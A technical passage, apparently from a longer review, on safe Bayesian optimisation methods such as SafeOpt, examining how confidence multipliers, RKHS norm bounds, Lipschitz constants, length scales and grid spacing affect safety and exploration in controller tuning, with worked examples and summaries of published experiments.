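K is again the matrix of kernel values between the tested inputs. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information the actual measurements carry about f. A new measurement at x adds ln(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²) to it, where σ(x) is the standard deviation just before the measurement, so SafeOpt can update β from numbers it already has. Another flight at a well-measured setting adds almost nothing. In the preprint of their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues omit a square root on the determinant from the general formula, though their next line implies it. The formula as printed gives a wider interval than necessary. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) uses the name AY-GP-UCB for GP-UCB with the thesis's bound and IGP-UCB for GP-UCB with Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound.

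Comparing multipliers alone can mislead, because the formulas do not all multiply the same σ. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires the GP model to use a noise variance of at least 1, however small the real noise is, which makes σ larger. The table shows the effect for ten measurements at one input, with prior variance 1, B = 10, δ = 0.01 and a noise level of 0.01. The first two rows keep γ at 5.

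| Formula | Noise variance in the GP | β | σ at the input | Half-width β·σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, used in SafeOpt | 0.0001 | 703 | 0.003 | 2.2 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1 | 10.05 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Determinant form | 0.0001 | 14.6 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Here the second formula gives a wider interval than the first, even though its multiplier is seventy times smaller. The determinant form has a larger multiplier than the second formula, but its interval is about 65 times narrower because the model can use the true noise level.

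### How wide intervals stall exploration

Suppose the seed is the only certified setting and the safety threshold is 0. The prior variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every flight at the seed scores 0.5. After one flight, the GP predicts a score of 0.495 there, with a standard deviation of 0.0995. At β = 2 the lower bound is about 0.30, so SafeOpt can certify any setting where the Lipschitz constant limits the drop from the seed to at most 0.30.

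At β = 10 the same flight gives a lower bound of −0.50. The second flight raises it to −0.21, the third to −0.08 and the fourth to just under zero. SafeOpt treats the seed's lower bound as 0 during these flights because the engineer has vouched for it, but any fall from 0 would cross the threshold. The fifth flight raises the calculated bound to 0.05, which could certify only a neighbouring setting very close to the seed.

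If the nearest neighbour on the grid requires a margin of 0.25, the number of flights at the seed is roughly

(β σₙ / (0.5 − 0.25))²,

so it grows with the square of β. The exact counts are as follows, with δ = 0.01 and with β recalculated after every flight where the determinant form applies.

| Multiplier | β when the neighbour is certified | Flights needed at the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 1 |
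| Determinant form, B = 2.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Fixed at 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Determinant form, B = 10 | 14.2 | 33 |
| Determinant form, B = 20 | 24.3 | 95 |
| Fixed at 703 | 703 | about 79,000 |

In principle, a larger β only delays expansion, because the reachable set depends on f, L, h and ε but not on β. As flights accumulate at one setting, σ shrinks faster than β grows, so the lower bound eventually comes close to the true value. But an engineer who has planned twenty flights would see no expansion in the last three rows of the table, and could not tell whether the neighbour is unsafe or the intervals are just wide.

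Wide intervals also slow the search for the best input within the safe set. They raise the upper bounds, so more inputs remain possible maximisers and SafeOpt must measure each one more often to rule it out. The theoretical stopping time contains β² for the same reason. In the earlier example with six candidates, increasing β from 2 to 703 raises the stopping time from at least 8,000 trials to more than 980 million.

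### The fixed values used in practice

Almost nobody has run SafeOpt with the β that its theorem prescribes. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type method used a rule of thumb, usually a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 for their quadrotor, as did Turchetta and colleagues in a 2016 paper on safe exploration. Helwa and colleagues used 3 for a tracking controller in 2019, as did Baumann and colleagues in 2021 for GoSafe, a robot-learning method. Sukhija and colleagues used 4 in 2023 for its successor, GoSafeOpt.

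Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest why. The formula in the 2015 paper has very large constants, and the 2017 formula can be hard to evaluate because of γ. A multiplier of 2 also seems justified because it gives the familiar 95 per cent interval for a normal distribution, but that interval covers only one input at a time.

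In the determinant form, the noise allowance is already 3.7 after one measurement if δ = 0.01, the model's noise variance is 0.01 and the actual noise is of the same size. Fixed multipliers of 2 and 3 are therefore too small even for B = 0. A multiplier of 4 leaves less than 0.3 for B, and a function with a norm that small stays within 0.3 prior standard deviations of zero. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so narrower intervals may still hold for a particular function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

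An engineer cannot fix this by trying several values of β, because only an unsafe flight would reveal that β = 2 is too small. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt with an arbitrary constant is a form of cautious optimisation, which may be useful but solves a different problem.

### Testing β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on the range from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random inputs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The GP had the correct kernel and noise level, so β was the only questionable setting.

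On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets for a function led to intervals that missed it somewhere. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average. It would reach that maximum only if β = 2 failed in every data set for some functions and in none for the others. The failures must therefore have come largely from a minority of functions for which β = 2 failed in most data sets. Interpolation error would produce this pattern because it depends on the function and tends to recur in every data set, whereas the noise changes each time.

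In the preprint of their paper, Fiedler and colleagues define and check the functions on the range from −2 to 2 but place the measurements only between 0 and 1. The published version gives the range from 0 to 1 for both the functions and the measurements, with the same failure count. If the preprint describes what they ran, many of the failures may lie in regions without data.

In an experiment with β = 2, SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. The safety threshold was slightly below the function's average value, and L was 1.1 times the steepest slope found on a fine grid, so it was valid.

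If β is too small, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe setting even when L is valid. Suppose a certified setting has a true score of 0.3, but β is so small that its lower bound is 0.5. If L allows the score to fall by 0.4 between that setting and a neighbour, SafeOpt gives the neighbour a lower bound of 0.1 and certifies it, although its true score may be −0.1. SafeOpt can also use the GP's interpolated lower bound at a certified setting that has never been flown to certify another setting still farther from the data. Because SafeOpt intersects each interval with the previous one, later flights cannot lower a bound that is too high.

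Fiedler and colleagues chose that function because it produced many violations. They argue that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function the assumptions allow. This is a valid argument against the guarantee, but a function chosen this way is little guide to a typical run. Over all 100 functions, 3.95 per cent of the runs at β = 2 were unsafe.

### A valid multiplier and its price

As a remedy, Fiedler and colleagues tested the original algorithm with β from the determinant form, a combination they call Real-β-SafeOpt. The algorithm and the determinant form already existed, but the researchers knew of no earlier experiment that combined them. Real-β-SafeOpt still needs a value for B, and obtaining one for a real system is a separate problem.

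The experiment used the true norm, a quarter of it and twice it. The researchers ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, starting each run from two safe inputs. For Real-β-SafeOpt, they accepted a risk of 1 per cent. Final performance is how far the function's value at the recommended input lies from the safety threshold towards the maximum, as a fraction of the full distance, averaged over the runs.

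| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the correct B, none of the million runs was unsafe, although an accepted risk of 1 per cent would have permitted about 10,000 unsafe runs. The formula has to hold for the worst function of norm 10 and the worst noise, and the random test functions were evidently easier than that. This extra caution kept 30 per cent of the runs from exploring beyond the two starting inputs, presumably because the lower bounds there were too low to certify any other input as safe. Doubling B to 20 could not improve on zero violations, and it more than doubled the number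 of runs that never left the starting inputs.

Final performance falls much less steeply than the share of successful starts, because a run that never leaves its starting inputs is still scored on the better of them, and a randomly chosen safe input is often well above the threshold. A reader who saw only the quadrotor's score of 76.69 per cent could therefore miss that two runs out of three returned the initial controller.

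With B = 2.5, the formula reached the same final performance as a fixed β of 2 with less than a quarter of the unsafe runs, so even with a bad value of B it was better on average than no formula. Its average rate of unsafe runs was 0.859 per cent, below the accepted 1 per cent, and an engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that the guarantee held. But the rate for the worst function was 13.38 per cent. The engineer has only one function and cannot repeat the run 10,000 times to find out whether it resembles the worst one.

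Fiedler and colleagues reject comparing the performance of the fixed constant and the computed β directly, because only the computed β is meant to meet the safety requirement. The table still shows the drawbacks of each choice. No setting in it combines zero violations with a high rate of successful starts, and which setting comes closest would depend on the true norm, which the engineer does not know. LoSBO, a variant in the same paper, avoids this particular choice by leaving β out of the safety rule.

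The multiplier is always larger than the norm bound B, so at B = 10 the intervals are more than five times as wide as at β = 2. The 2021 paper by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe describes its bound as rigorous and practical, and the 2024 paper adds that the resulting intervals are rarely much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb. That last claim can be true only for functions with a small norm.

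### A misjudged length scale

The GP had the correct kernel in all of these tests. In practice, the engineer also has to choose the length scale, and a wrong choice can invalidate the intervals even if β comes from a proven formula.

Suppose the true length scale is ℓ and the engineer enters 4ℓ. After one flight at the seed, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a squared-exponential kernel, the correct model has a standard deviation of 0.99 at a distance of 2ℓ from the seed. The wrong model gives about half that, 0.48, from the same data, because 2ℓ is only half of the length scale the engineer entered.

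The norm also changes, because it depends on the kernel. A function that equals 1 at the seed and −1 at a distance of 2ℓ has a norm of at least 1.5 under the true kernel and at least 4.1 under the wrong one. The longer length scale therefore shrinks σ and raises the B that the engineer would need. With a squared-exponential kernel on a continuous range, the true function may not belong to the wrong kernel's RKHS, and then no finite B is large enough.

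Fiedler and colleagues also tested a fourfold overestimate with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. They gave Real-β-SafeOpt the norm under the true kernel, an accepted risk of 1 per cent and 20 trials per run. The paper reports that 12.57 per cent of all runs were unsafe, but also that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43 per cent). These figures cannot both be right, because each function had the same number of runs, so the overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate. The preprint and the published version contain the same conflict. Either way, at least one function had unsafe runs at more than nine times the accepted rate.

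Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe showed in 2021 that certain errors in the model weaken their bound only gradually. But the length scale still needs to be roughly right, because one that was four times too long broke the guarantee here.

Underestimating the length scale mainly reduces performance. A flight at one setting then barely reduces σ at neighbouring settings, so σ stays large between the tested settings. With a length scale one-fifth of the true value, performance fell further than it did with the overestimate. The choice of kernel family mattered less. When the researchers generated functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the GP a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale, performance was essentially the same.

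Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often re-estimates the length scale as data come in. This is risky in SafeOpt because the early data all come from a small region around the seed, where a function can look much smoother than it is elsewhere. Changing the length scale also changes the norm of f, so a B that was valid for the old kernel may be too small for the new one. The safety theorem assumes a fixed kernel, so it does not cover a run in which the engineer increases the length scale after a few smooth flights and leaves B unchanged.

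## How the Lipschitz constant limits what can be certified

Even with a correct norm bound and length scale, SafeOpt can certify an input only if it lies close enough to one already in the safe set. The Lipschitz constant L sets the maximum distance. If L is below the true maximum slope, SafeOpt can certify unsafe inputs. If L is larger than necessary, each step outwards is shorter, so SafeOpt needs more trials and, on a grid, can stop exploring altogether.

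### The certified ball

SafeOpt certifies x′ from a certified input x when the lower bound at x, reduced by L · d(x, x′), is still at least h. If that lower bound is ℓ (here not the length scale), the rule holds exactly when

d(x, x′) ≤ (ℓ − h) / L.

One lower bound therefore certifies every candidate in a ball of radius (ℓ − h)/L around x (an interval with one parameter, a disc with two). With h = 0 and ℓ = 0.9, the radius is 0.45 if L = 2 and 0.09 if L = 10. Doubling L halves the radius, which reduces the ball's volume to an eighth when there are three controller parameters.

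SafeOpt could not use a larger ball without a further assumption, because L and ℓ alone cannot rule out a function that equals ℓ at the centre of the ball and falls with slope L in every direction. Such a function drops below h just outside the ball. The real function may look nothing like this cone.

The radius also shrinks to zero as ℓ approaches h, so inputs near the edge of the safe region can certify almost no neighbours. Inputs with ℓ well above h can certify points farther away.

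### Which inputs count as expanders

The same formula, with the upper bound u in place of ℓ, identifies the expanders. A certified input is an expander if some uncertified candidate lies within (u − h)/L of it. For example, if h = 0, u = 1 and the grid spacing is 0.05, the nearest uncertified candidate must be within ten grid steps when L = 2 and within two when L = 10.

With a small L, even inputs deep inside the safe set count as expanders, and SafeOpt can use trials on them although they are unlikely to enlarge the set. With a large L, only inputs close to the edge of the set qualify. If (u − h)/L is less than the grid spacing for every certified input, there are no expanders. None can appear later because upper bounds never rise, so SafeOpt measures only maximisers for the rest of the run.

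An engineer can use the seed's upper bound to tell whether more flights might end a stall. While the bound is above h plus the margin, which is L times the grid spacing, more flights may help. Once it has dropped below that level, the engineer needs a finer grid, a smaller L that is still valid, or a better seed. In the earlier example of a seed that scores 0.5, the nearest neighbour needed a margin of 0.25, and a fixed β of 10 required 17 flights to show it. If L were 60 per cent larger, the margin would be 0.4 and the same β would require 101 flights. If L were more than twice as large, the margin would exceed 0.5 and no number of flights would be enough.

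### An L that is too small and an L that is too large

Let f(x) = 1 − 2|x| with h = 0. The true maximum slope is 2, and every input with |x| ≤ 0.5 is safe. SafeOpt starts at 0 and measures f to within ε = 0.1 at each input, so in the worst case the lower bound at x is f(x) − 0.1.

Suppose the engineer enters L = 1. The lower bound at 0 is 0.9, so the ball extends to |x| = 0.9, where the true value is −0.8. On a grid with spacing 0.05, SafeOpt certifies 36 new candidates, 16 of them unsafe. It then picks the input with the widest confidence interval, which tends to be farthest from the data, so the next trial is likely to be among the worst of these candidates. The interval at 0 was correct. The safety proof fails at its last step, f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′), and better measurements cannot fix that.

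An invalid L does not always lead to an unsafe trial. With L = 1.8, the ball ends at exactly 0.5 and every certified input is safe, because the allowance for measurement error is large enough to offset the error in L. A run without unsafe trials is therefore weak evidence that L was valid. Two scores that differ by more than L and the noise allow would prove L invalid, but the engineer would learn this only after testing both inputs.

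Overestimating L does not compromise safety, because the value is still an upper limit on the slope. A modest overestimate also has little effect on what can be certified. The factor of 1.1 that Fiedler and colleagues used in their tests shortens every radius by 9 per cent. They could keep the factor that small because they knew the functions, whereas an engineer must choose L before the first trial and may allow a far larger margin.

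### The same function with four values of L

The table shows how far exploration gets on f(x) = 1 − 2|x| for four valid constants, first on a continuous line and then on a grid with spacing 0.05. A step means measuring the outermost certified input to within 0.1 and applying the Lipschitz rule once.

| L | Length of first step | Steps to get within 0.01 of 0.45, continuous line | Margin needed for one grid step | Outermost grid input certified |
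|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 37 | 1.0 | 0 |

On the continuous line, all four Lipschitz constants lead to the same limit, |x| = 0.45, where f is 0.1 and the worst-case lower bound is zero. From an input x > 0, the next step has length (0.9 − 2x)/L, so each step multiplies the remaining distance to 0.45 by 1 − 2/L. This distance halves with each step at L = 4 but shrinks by only a tenth at L = 20.

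At sixteen measurements per input, the earlier figure for this accuracy, exploring one side of the line takes up to 16 trials at L = 2 and up to 592 at L = 20. A real run would need fewer than 592, because the GP also learns about an input from measurements at its neighbours, but few engineers could run even a fraction of that many trials.

On the grid, L also changes where exploration ends. With L = 10, SafeOpt certifies one new grid point at a time until it reaches the point at 0.25. The function there is 0.5, but the lower bound may be only 0.4, and certifying the next point requires a lower bound of 0.5. With L = 20, the first ball has a radius of 0.045, which is less than the grid spacing, so SafeOpt cannot certify the seed's nearest neighbour, even though its true value is 0.9, nearly as good as the seed's.

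In this example the seed is the best input, so the engineer loses only knowledge of the safe region. If there were a higher peak at 0.4, SafeOpt would miss it with L = 10 or L = 20.

### Why every valid L has the same limit on a continuous range

Take any path that starts at the seed and along which f stays above h + ε, and let m be the lowest value of f on it. Once SafeOpt has measured a point on the path to accuracy ε, the certified ball around that point has a radius of at least

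(m − ε − h) / L.

This is the same positive number everywhere on the path, so a finite number of steps covers the whole path however large L is.

Exploration also cannot cross a dip in which f falls below h + ε. If an input x′ certifies x, then f(x′) is at least h + ε + L · d(x′, x). Along the straight line from x′ to x, f can fall by at most L · d(x′, x), so it stays at or above h + ε. The reachable set is therefore essentially the connected region around the seed where f exceeds h + ε. The only doubtful points are those where f equals h + ε exactly. The argument assumes a valid L, an input domain without holes and a seed at which f exceeds h + ε.

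A region that is reachable in theory may take more flights to reach than an engineer has. A path of length P can need about P · L / (m − ε − h) steps. If the path is one unit long, has a stretch only 0.05 above h + ε, and L is 10, the bound is 200 steps, so thirty flights may not be enough to reach the region beyond it.

### Why L and the grid spacing act together

Write Δ for the grid spacing. A certified input x′ can certify its neighbour only if

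f(x′) ≥ h + ε + L · Δ.

Certifying inputs several grid steps away does not avoid this condition. If x′ has enough margin to certify an input k grid steps away and L is valid, each grid point in between has enough margin to certify its neighbours. In one dimension, exploration therefore covers the unbroken run of grid points around the seed that meet the condition, plus one more point at each end.

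The product L · Δ acts like an increase in the safety threshold. At L = 20, making the grid ten times finer, with Δ = 0.005, reduces the required margin from 1.0 to 0.1. Exploration of f(x) = 1 − 2|x| then stops at x = 0.405, whereas on the coarser grid it could not leave the seed.

This also explains the earlier example with six candidates, in which SafeOpt could not get past an input with a value of 0.3 and so missed the best one. With L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, a step required a value of at least 0.6. If f is linear between neighbouring candidates, it never falls below 0.3, well above h + ε = 0.1, so the best input is reachable on a continuous range. Halving the spacing lowers the requirement to 0.35, which is still too high. A spacing of 0.025 lowers it to 0.225, and SafeOpt can cross.

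The finer grid has 21 candidates instead of six, and SafeOpt must cross the low stretch in smaller steps. This is usually manageable in one dimension, but the number of candidates grows much faster with several parameters.

The engineer cannot check the condition along the whole route, because f is unknown, but can check it at the seed. If the seed scores about 0.5, the threshold is 0, ε is 0.1 and L is 10, the grid spacing must be at most 0.04. With a coarser grid, SafeOpt may never certify any point except the seed.

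### Inputs with different units

The value of L depends on how the engineer measures distance between two settings. Kim and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically use Euclidean distance. For a controller whose parameters have different units, that choice can slow exploration as much as badly overestimating L.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned one quadrotor controller with two parameters, a time constant τ in seconds and a dimensionless damping ratio ζ. Suppose the score changes by at most 10 per second of τ and 0.5 per unit of ζ (these numbers are invented). The table shows how far from a certified input with a margin of 0.9 SafeOpt can certify new inputs when only one parameter changes.

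| Distance between two settings | Valid L | Reach in τ | Reach in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, τ in seconds | 10.01 | 0.090 s | 0.090 |
| Euclidean, τ in milliseconds | 0.50 | 0.0018 s | 1.8 |
| 10 × change in τ (seconds) + 0.5 × change in ζ | 1 | 0.090 s | 1.8 |

With τ in seconds, L has to be large enough to cover how steeply the score changes with τ. SafeOpt applies the same L to ζ, although the score hardly depends on ζ. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1 in ζ, one step would need a margin of about 1.0, so SafeOpt could never change ζ alone. Switching to milliseconds removes that problem but makes the reach in τ fifty times shorter. The controller and its performance are the same in both rows.

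The third distance weights each parameter by how strongly it can affect the score, which allows points farther away to be certified in both directions. SafeOpt's theory permits this weighting because the 2015 paper requires only that f be Lipschitz "with respect to some metric". Berkenkamp and colleagues confirm that the results also hold for their version with several constraints.

The weights are additional assumptions about slopes. The GP can provide a first guess if its kernel has a separate length scale for each parameter, because a shorter length scale allows a steeper slope. Dividing each parameter by its length scale before computing distances makes the parameters comparable, but an error in a length scale then also distorts the distances.

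### One constant for a slope that varies

Rescaling helps when the score's slope differs between parameters, but not when the slope varies along a single parameter. A quadrotor's score might change little over a wide range of settings and then drop sharply where the vehicle becomes unstable. L has to be at least as large as the steepest slope in that drop, and SafeOpt applies the same L everywhere.

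Suppose the score is 1 over a plateau that extends two units from the seed, and beyond it lies a cliff with slope 10. The cliff requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. With that constant, h = 0 and ε = 0.1, each step across the plateau covers only 0.09, so SafeOpt needs 23 steps to reach the far end. A constant of 0.5 would be more than enough on the plateau and would reduce this to two steps. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, a constant of 10 means that each step needs a margin of 1.0. The available margin is only 0.9, so SafeOpt never leaves the seed.

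The engineer could safely use the smaller constant on the plateau if they knew where the plateau ended, but the experiment is usually run to find that out.

The safety proof does not require the permitted fall to grow in proportion to distance. Fiedler and colleagues point out, for a variant of SafeOpt, that L · d can be replaced by any continuous, strictly increasing function φ(d) that starts at zero, provided f never falls by more than φ(d) over a distance d. The last step of SafeOpt's own proof works in the same way. For instance, suppose the engineer knows that there is a single cliff, that it has slope 10 and a height of 0.5, and that the score changes elsewhere by at most 0.5 per unit. Over any distance d above 0.05, the fall is then at most

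φ(d) = 0.5 + 0.5 (d − 0.05).

An input with a margin of 0.9 can certify others up to 0.85 away, compared with 0.09 under L = 10. This works because the drop in the score is limited. If the cliff is a loss of stability that takes the score far below the threshold, φ must allow for a large drop over a short distance, and the gain disappears.

A similar loss occurs when there are several safety functions and the engineer uses one L for all of them. In StageOpt, Sui and colleagues give each safety function its own constant. Suppose a robot hand has a margin of 0.3 on a force limit with a slope of at most 2, and a margin of 0.9 on a temperature limit with a slope of at most 10, each in its own units. Dividing each margin by its slope gives radii of 0.15 and 0.09, so the hand can move 0.09. A common constant of 10 would reduce the first radius, and with it the permitted move, to 0.03. StageOpt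 can also use one neighbour to certify a new setting for force and another to certify it for temperature.

### Experiments that vary L

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, compared their own exploration rule, which does not use L, with the expansion stage of StageOpt at several values of L. They modified StageOpt to certify inputs from the GP's confidence intervals, with β = 2, and to use L only to identify expanders. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of L on the choice of trials. They cannot show unsafe certification from a small L or the short steps that a large L causes in SafeOpt's original rule.

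One test used the function f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05 with a threshold of 0, a seed at x = 0 and 500 candidate inputs. Every input is safe, but f climbs steeply to the left and flattens just above the threshold to the right. Its slope has magnitude 7.4 at x = −2 and 0.14 at x = 2, so a Lipschitz constant that is valid at the first point is more than fifty times larger than needed at the second.

Bottero and colleagues found that both high and low values of L slowed the growth of the safe set. When L was too low, StageOpt treated almost every certified input as an expander and spent trials on the left, where they were unlikely to expand the safe set. When L was too high, it ran out of expanders as soon as the predicted values on the right came close to the threshold. Overestimating L therefore does not compromise safety but can end the search, while underestimating it wastes trials even when L is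 not used to certify inputs.

The larger test used 100 random functions of two parameters, drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. Each run had 100 trials on a 700 by 700 grid of candidates. Distances came from the kernel, so the values of L are not slopes per unit of input. Bottero and colleagues describe StageOpt's performance as "heavily affected by the choice of L". Their own rule certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any tested value of L.

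The results were the same for L = 0 and L = 1. With L = 0, every certified input is an expander as long as some candidate is uncertified, so StageOpt measures the certified input with the widest interval. Setting L = 1 evidently excluded too few inputs to change the outcome. The average rate of unsafe trials was between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent for all methods and settings, as expected when the GP alone decides which inputs are safe.

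L mattered much less in a simulated control task. A controller with three parameters had to balance a pole on a moving cart without letting it tilt by more than 0.28 radians. Over 100 runs, StageOpt with different values of L and the rule without L needed similar numbers of trials, and both eventually certified the full safe set. The rates of unsafe trials were also similar, at 5.0 per cent for StageOpt and 5.5 per cent for the other rule. L cannot have caused the unsafe trials, because both methods certified inputs using the GP's intervals.

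## Setting the constants before any trial is allowed

SafeOpt needs L and B before its first trial. The engineer cannot find them by trial and error, because only an unsafe flight would show that a value was too small.

The length scale also has to be right beforehand, because B is defined only relative to it. Stenger and colleagues list many control experiments that kept the GP settings fixed, and note that the most common choice is a Matérn kernel with a short length scale. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong GP settings led to safety violations. The noise level is easier to obtain, because the engineer can fly the seed controller several times and look at the spread of the scores.

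### Sources for the Lipschitz constant

In the 2015 experiments, Sui and colleagues took L from the gradients of functions drawn from the GP prior. For a squared-exponential kernel, the slope of such a function at any one input is normally distributed with standard deviation s/ℓ, which is about 7 for s = 1 and a length scale of 0.14. L has to bound the steepest slope anywhere, which is larger. Rice's formula gives the expected number of times a random function crosses a given level. It implies that about half of these functions have a slope above 14 somewhere on a range of length 1, and about one in a hundred has a slope above 25.

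An engineer who trusts the prior could set the Lipschitz constant to 25 and accept a 1 per cent risk that it is too small. But that risk estimate holds only if the assumed length scale is correct. If the true length scale were 0.07, most functions would have a Lipschitz constant above 25.

Physical knowledge can replace the prior if the engineer can trace how a parameter affects the score. Suppose the score falls by at most 4 per metre of tracking error, and the tracking error changes by at most 0.5 metres per unit of a controller gain. Then L = 2 is valid for that gain. The engineer can get the first number from the definition of the score but needs a model of the vehicle to get the second, and there may be no useful bound on the second near the point where the vehicle becomes unstable.

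Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. The engineer can evaluate thousands of settings in a simulator at no risk and take the steepest slope, but this is the slope of the simulated score. The real score is the simulated score plus an error, and a valid L has to cover the slopes of both. Even a small error can have a steep slope. For example, an error that never exceeds 0.05 but oscillates with a period of 0.1 can reach a slope of 3.1. An engineer who has checked the simulator against a few real flights knows something about the size of the error but very little about its slope.

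Each pair of settings tested in real flights gives a slope, which is the difference in score divided by the distance between the settings. Without noise, none of these slopes can exceed the true maximum, so the largest is only a lower bound on L. The pairs also all come from the region already certified, and the steep drop that matters may lie outside it. Noise can also make the estimate too high. For two flights 0.05 apart and a noise level of 0.1, noise alone adds an error to the slope with a standard deviation of 2.8. An engineer with a single seed has no pairs to use before the first trial.

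### Estimating L during the run

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, have the optimiser estimate L during the run. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by performance, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The safe version moves any candidate outside the certified balls to a nearby point inside them. As in SafeOpt, the radius of each ball is the safety margin divided by L, but the algorithm assumes noiseless measurements, so it uses the measured values directly.

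To estimate L, the algorithm fits a GP to the candidates from the last five batches and searches for the steepest gradient of the GP's prediction. This estimate can be badly wrong when there is little data. After a single measurement, the prediction is a bump that decays to the prior mean, so its slope depends on the measured score and the length scale, and hardly at all on the true function. A seed that scored exactly the prior mean would give L = 0. Uchida and colleagues therefore set L to a hand-chosen minimum of 100 when there is only one seed, and never let the first estimate fall below that value. Distances are relative to the current search distribution, so this is not a slope in the original units.

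The algorithm then multiplies the estimate by two correction factors. Until the five batches are full, the first factor is 10^(1/N) for N data points, so with ten seeds it raises L by 26 per cent. The second starts at 1 and grows only after violations. If two of eight candidates in a batch are unsafe, the algorithm multiplies this factor by 10^(2/8), or about 1.8. The factor shrinks again after batches without violations.

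In one test, about half of the search space was unsafe, and each of the 50 runs per function started from ten random safe seeds. With five parameters, more than 75 per cent of the runs had no unsafe evaluation. With twenty parameters, the algorithm tested unsafe candidates in its early batches on two of the four functions. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to a GP fitted to too little data. In a second test, the safety function had the same slope everywhere, and the median number of unsafe evaluations was zero on every function. Overestimating L still slowed the early search on the simplest function.

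So the estimate was worst at the start, when errors matter most for SafeOpt. Uchida and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they note that some engineers can accept a few unsafe evaluations, such as those with several robots of the same type. For comparison, they gave SafeOpt a value of L computed from the true gradients, which no engineer would have, on a grid covering the search space.

### Deriving L from the norm bound

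An engineer who already has a norm bound does not need a separate source for L. In an RKHS, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the copy of the kernel centred on x. The difference between two values is therefore

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩,

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x′) ≤ B · d_k(x, x′),

where d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)) is the kernel distance. It is zero for identical inputs and grows as their correlation falls. For a squared-exponential kernel with s = 1, it is at most d(x, x′)/ℓ, which gives the constant already mentioned, L = B/ℓ. Limiting the kernel distance in the same way gives constants for the Matérn kernels, whose usual label is a smoothness number.

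| Kernel with s = 1 | Smallest L that covers every function of norm B | Value for B = 10, ℓ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | B/ℓ | 71 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 1.29 B/ℓ | 92 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 1.73 B/ℓ | 124 |
| Matérn 1/2 | None | None |

The norm and length scale in the last column are those of the test functions that Fiedler and colleagues used. The value of 71 is almost three times the 25 that covered 99 per cent of the draws from the GP prior. The norm bound alone does not justify a lower value, because the function B · (x/ℓ) · exp(−x²/2ℓ²) has norm B and a slope of exactly B/ℓ at zero. With B = 10, this function climbs from −6.1 to 6.1 within two length scales. A score that always stays between −2 and 2 cannot climb that far, but the norm bound does not include this restriction on the range.

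Caution also compounds. An engineer who is unsure and therefore doubles B and halves the length scale ends up with four times the L.

### Kernel distance in place of L

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, leave out L and put the kernel distance directly into the safe-set rule. With one safety function, an already certified input x certifies x′ if

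lower bound at x − B · d_k(x, x′) ≥ h.

The expander test changes in the same way. The kernel rule is a special case of replacing L · d with another function of distance. It gives the engineer one fewer constant to set but hardly lengthens the steps. With a margin of 0.9, B = 10, and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14, both rules reach a distance of 0.0126. The kernel distance levels off at large distances while L · d keeps growing, but the two differ noticeably only over distances where f may fall by several units. On a grid with a spacing of 0.05, the kernel rule still needs a margin of 3.5 for one step. If the engineer has scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, hardly any inputs have a margin that large.

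The kernel rule also works for the Matérn 1/2 kernel, for which B does not imply any Lipschitz constant L, but the reach with the same numbers is only 0.0006.

If B sets both the width of the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz constant L, a B that is too small makes the intervals too narrow and the bound on how far f can fall between inputs too low. If L is chosen separately, that bound can still be right even when B is too small.

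In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) applied the idea to a group of agents, such as vehicles driving in a platoon, that share one performance score. Each agent knows only its own parameters and those of its neighbours. It treats the effect of all the others as a change over time, which the kernel has to describe. The norm bound must then hold for every agent in every trial. The bounded function includes how other agents will change their parameters during the run, so the engineer would have to bound the norm of a function that depends on the algorithm's future choices.

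### Why prior knowledge rarely gives B

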